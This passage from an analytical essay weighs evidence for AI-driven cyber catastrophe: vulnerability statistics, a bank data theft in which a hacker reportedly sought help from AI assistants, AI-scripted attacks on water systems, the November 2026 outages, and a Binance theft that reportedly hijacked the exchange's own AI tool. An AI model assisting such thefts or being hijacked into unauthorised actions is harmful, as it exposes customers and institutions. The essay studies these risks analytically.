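However, if the share of flaws that attackers use stays the same while the total grows, the number they use grows too. At 1.4%, attackers have used about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, while the figure for 2025 would be fewer than 700. VulnCheck's share is therefore compatible with Bridgewater's doubling. The share for 2026 may also rise, because attackers have had only weeks to work on the flaws disclosed in the autumn.

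Repairs are another problem. VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The fixed share is therefore about 4%, though it may be higher because the list may omit some repairs. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and AI can produce reports faster than they can read them.

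Attar and Habib think defenders have already used up their best opportunity. Project Glasswing began in April 2026, and downloadable models with serious hacking ability arrived that summer, a delay of a few months, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expected restrictions to achieve. Attar and Habib also argue that AI-written code adds flaws faster than anyone can remove them, even if each line is slightly safer than one a person would write. If AI halved the number of flaws per line but programmers produced three times as much code, there would be 50% more flaws in total.

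Together, these figures support the claim that attacks are becoming more frequent and that defenders have less time, but they don't measure how likely a very large attack is. A rise from 700 exploited flaws to 1,400 could mean twice as many small thefts, or someone could use one of the additional flaws to build another NotPetya.

### The attacks on South Korean banks

The clearest example of AI making one person more dangerous comes from South Korea. Curi describes a campaign against the country's financial organisations, including reported breaches at two banks. The security company CrowdStrike linked it to a hacker from China who allegedly used AI tools, including the Chinese model DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of customers. The hacker also asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to help find places to sell the data.

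If the account is right, one person did what might once have required a small gang. Halstead and Righetti warned about this change, although stealing data from two banks is much easier than building a worm that works on ten million computers. The attacker stole data but did not stop payments, so customers could presumably still use their accounts. The campaign would not have counted under RAND's question unless someone linked the attacker to a state.

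South Korea and Japan have started to respond to a wave of such attacks. South Korea's government has introduced a law that would require companies to appoint senior security executives and would fine those with repeated breaches. Japan has set aside ¥10 billion, about $63 million. Attar and Habib think these measures are useful but insufficient, because neither government is helping the volunteers who maintain the open-source software that much of the internet runs on.

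Hackers have also attacked American water systems. Axios reports that one attacker used a script that AI had apparently written. Hackers used to need a long time to understand the unusual equipment in a waterworks, but experts told Axios that AI models have greatly reduced that work.

### The outages of November 2026

The warnings became more persuasive because two large systems failed in the same week. Microsoft's email and other office services malfunctioned worldwide on 12 November and did not fully recover until the next day. On 13 November, the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted takeoffs nationwide for more than four hours, delaying over 10,000 flights, according to *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026).

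Neither incident appears to have been an attack. *Microsoft apologizes after major Outlook outage worldwide, blames technical issue* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that Microsoft found no evidence of one. The company also denied that AI was the cause, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. The FAA had recently introduced an AI system called SMART, but officials blamed ageing equipment instead, according to *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026).

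ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026) gives Microsoft's explanation. In July, a fix for some of its network servers introduced a bug that took effect only when the servers were very busy. In November, demand surged while fewer servers than usual were running. Requests piled up until the servers stopped responding. As engineers brought each server back, the waiting traffic overwhelmed it again. This was a cascading failure. The reduced number of servers would have done no harm by itself.

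The FAA's failure began with an update to the network that connects its air traffic control systems, according to sources quoted in CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). A contractor later said incompatible routers had flooded the network with messages, as Scripps News' *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop* (2026) reported.

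VandeHei and Allen write that most of the month's failures seem to have come from organisations trying to protect their systems against future attacks. That may be true, but the published explanations don't establish it. Microsoft's bug came from a fix and the FAA's crash followed an update, but neither explanation gives security as the reason for the change.

If VandeHei and Allen are right, AI contributed indirectly, by frightening people into hurried changes. Under a strict reading of "would not have happened without AI", an air disaster after such a change would be AI-driven, even if no AI had interacted with the system. Few people would accept that label, and investigators would struggle to prove the link. But a forecaster who leaves out this indirect effect may underestimate how much disruption better AI will cause.

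The outages are weak evidence for Bridgewater's forecast. Attar and Habib opened with the Microsoft failure the day after it began. They admitted that they didn't know the details, but described it as a type of disruption that AI-driven hacking would make more common. Microsoft's explanation has since ruled out an attack. The outages were also small compared with a catastrophe. Even if each delayed flight had cost $100,000, which is surely too much, 10,000 of them would have cost $1 billion, a hundredth of the panel's threshold.

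### Whether the Binance theft was AI-driven

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's investigation found that the thieves had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element in the theft and that the other steps needed no AI. The theft doesn't fit neatly into any of the usual routes to disaster. People planned it, so it wasn't an accident or the work of a runaway agent. But the AI that mattered was the victim's, so limiting what hackers can download would not have prevented that part of the theft.

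The forecasting questions' rules would classify this theft differently. The loss is far above the $1 billion in Metaculus's easier question, but the theft is hard to call a malfunction because the thieves meant the tool to do what it did. The panel's threshold of $100 billion is about sixteen times the loss. RAND's question had already closed. Had it still been open, the FBI's statement would have met the condition on state involvement, but somebody would have had to decide whether a cryptocurrency exchange is critical infrastructure and in which country the disruption took place. Theft also moves money without destroying it, so a rule about "damage" should specify whether stolen funds count.

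The hardest question is whether AI played a substantial part. If the thieves could have tricked an employee into doing the same, the theft would probably have happened anyway, and AI was only the easiest way in. If the tool could approve or combine actions that no single employee was allowed to take, then Binance created the opportunity by installing the tool. Banks and grid companies that give an AI assistant broad access face the same risk, and they can check in advance whether the assistant has powers they would never give to one person.
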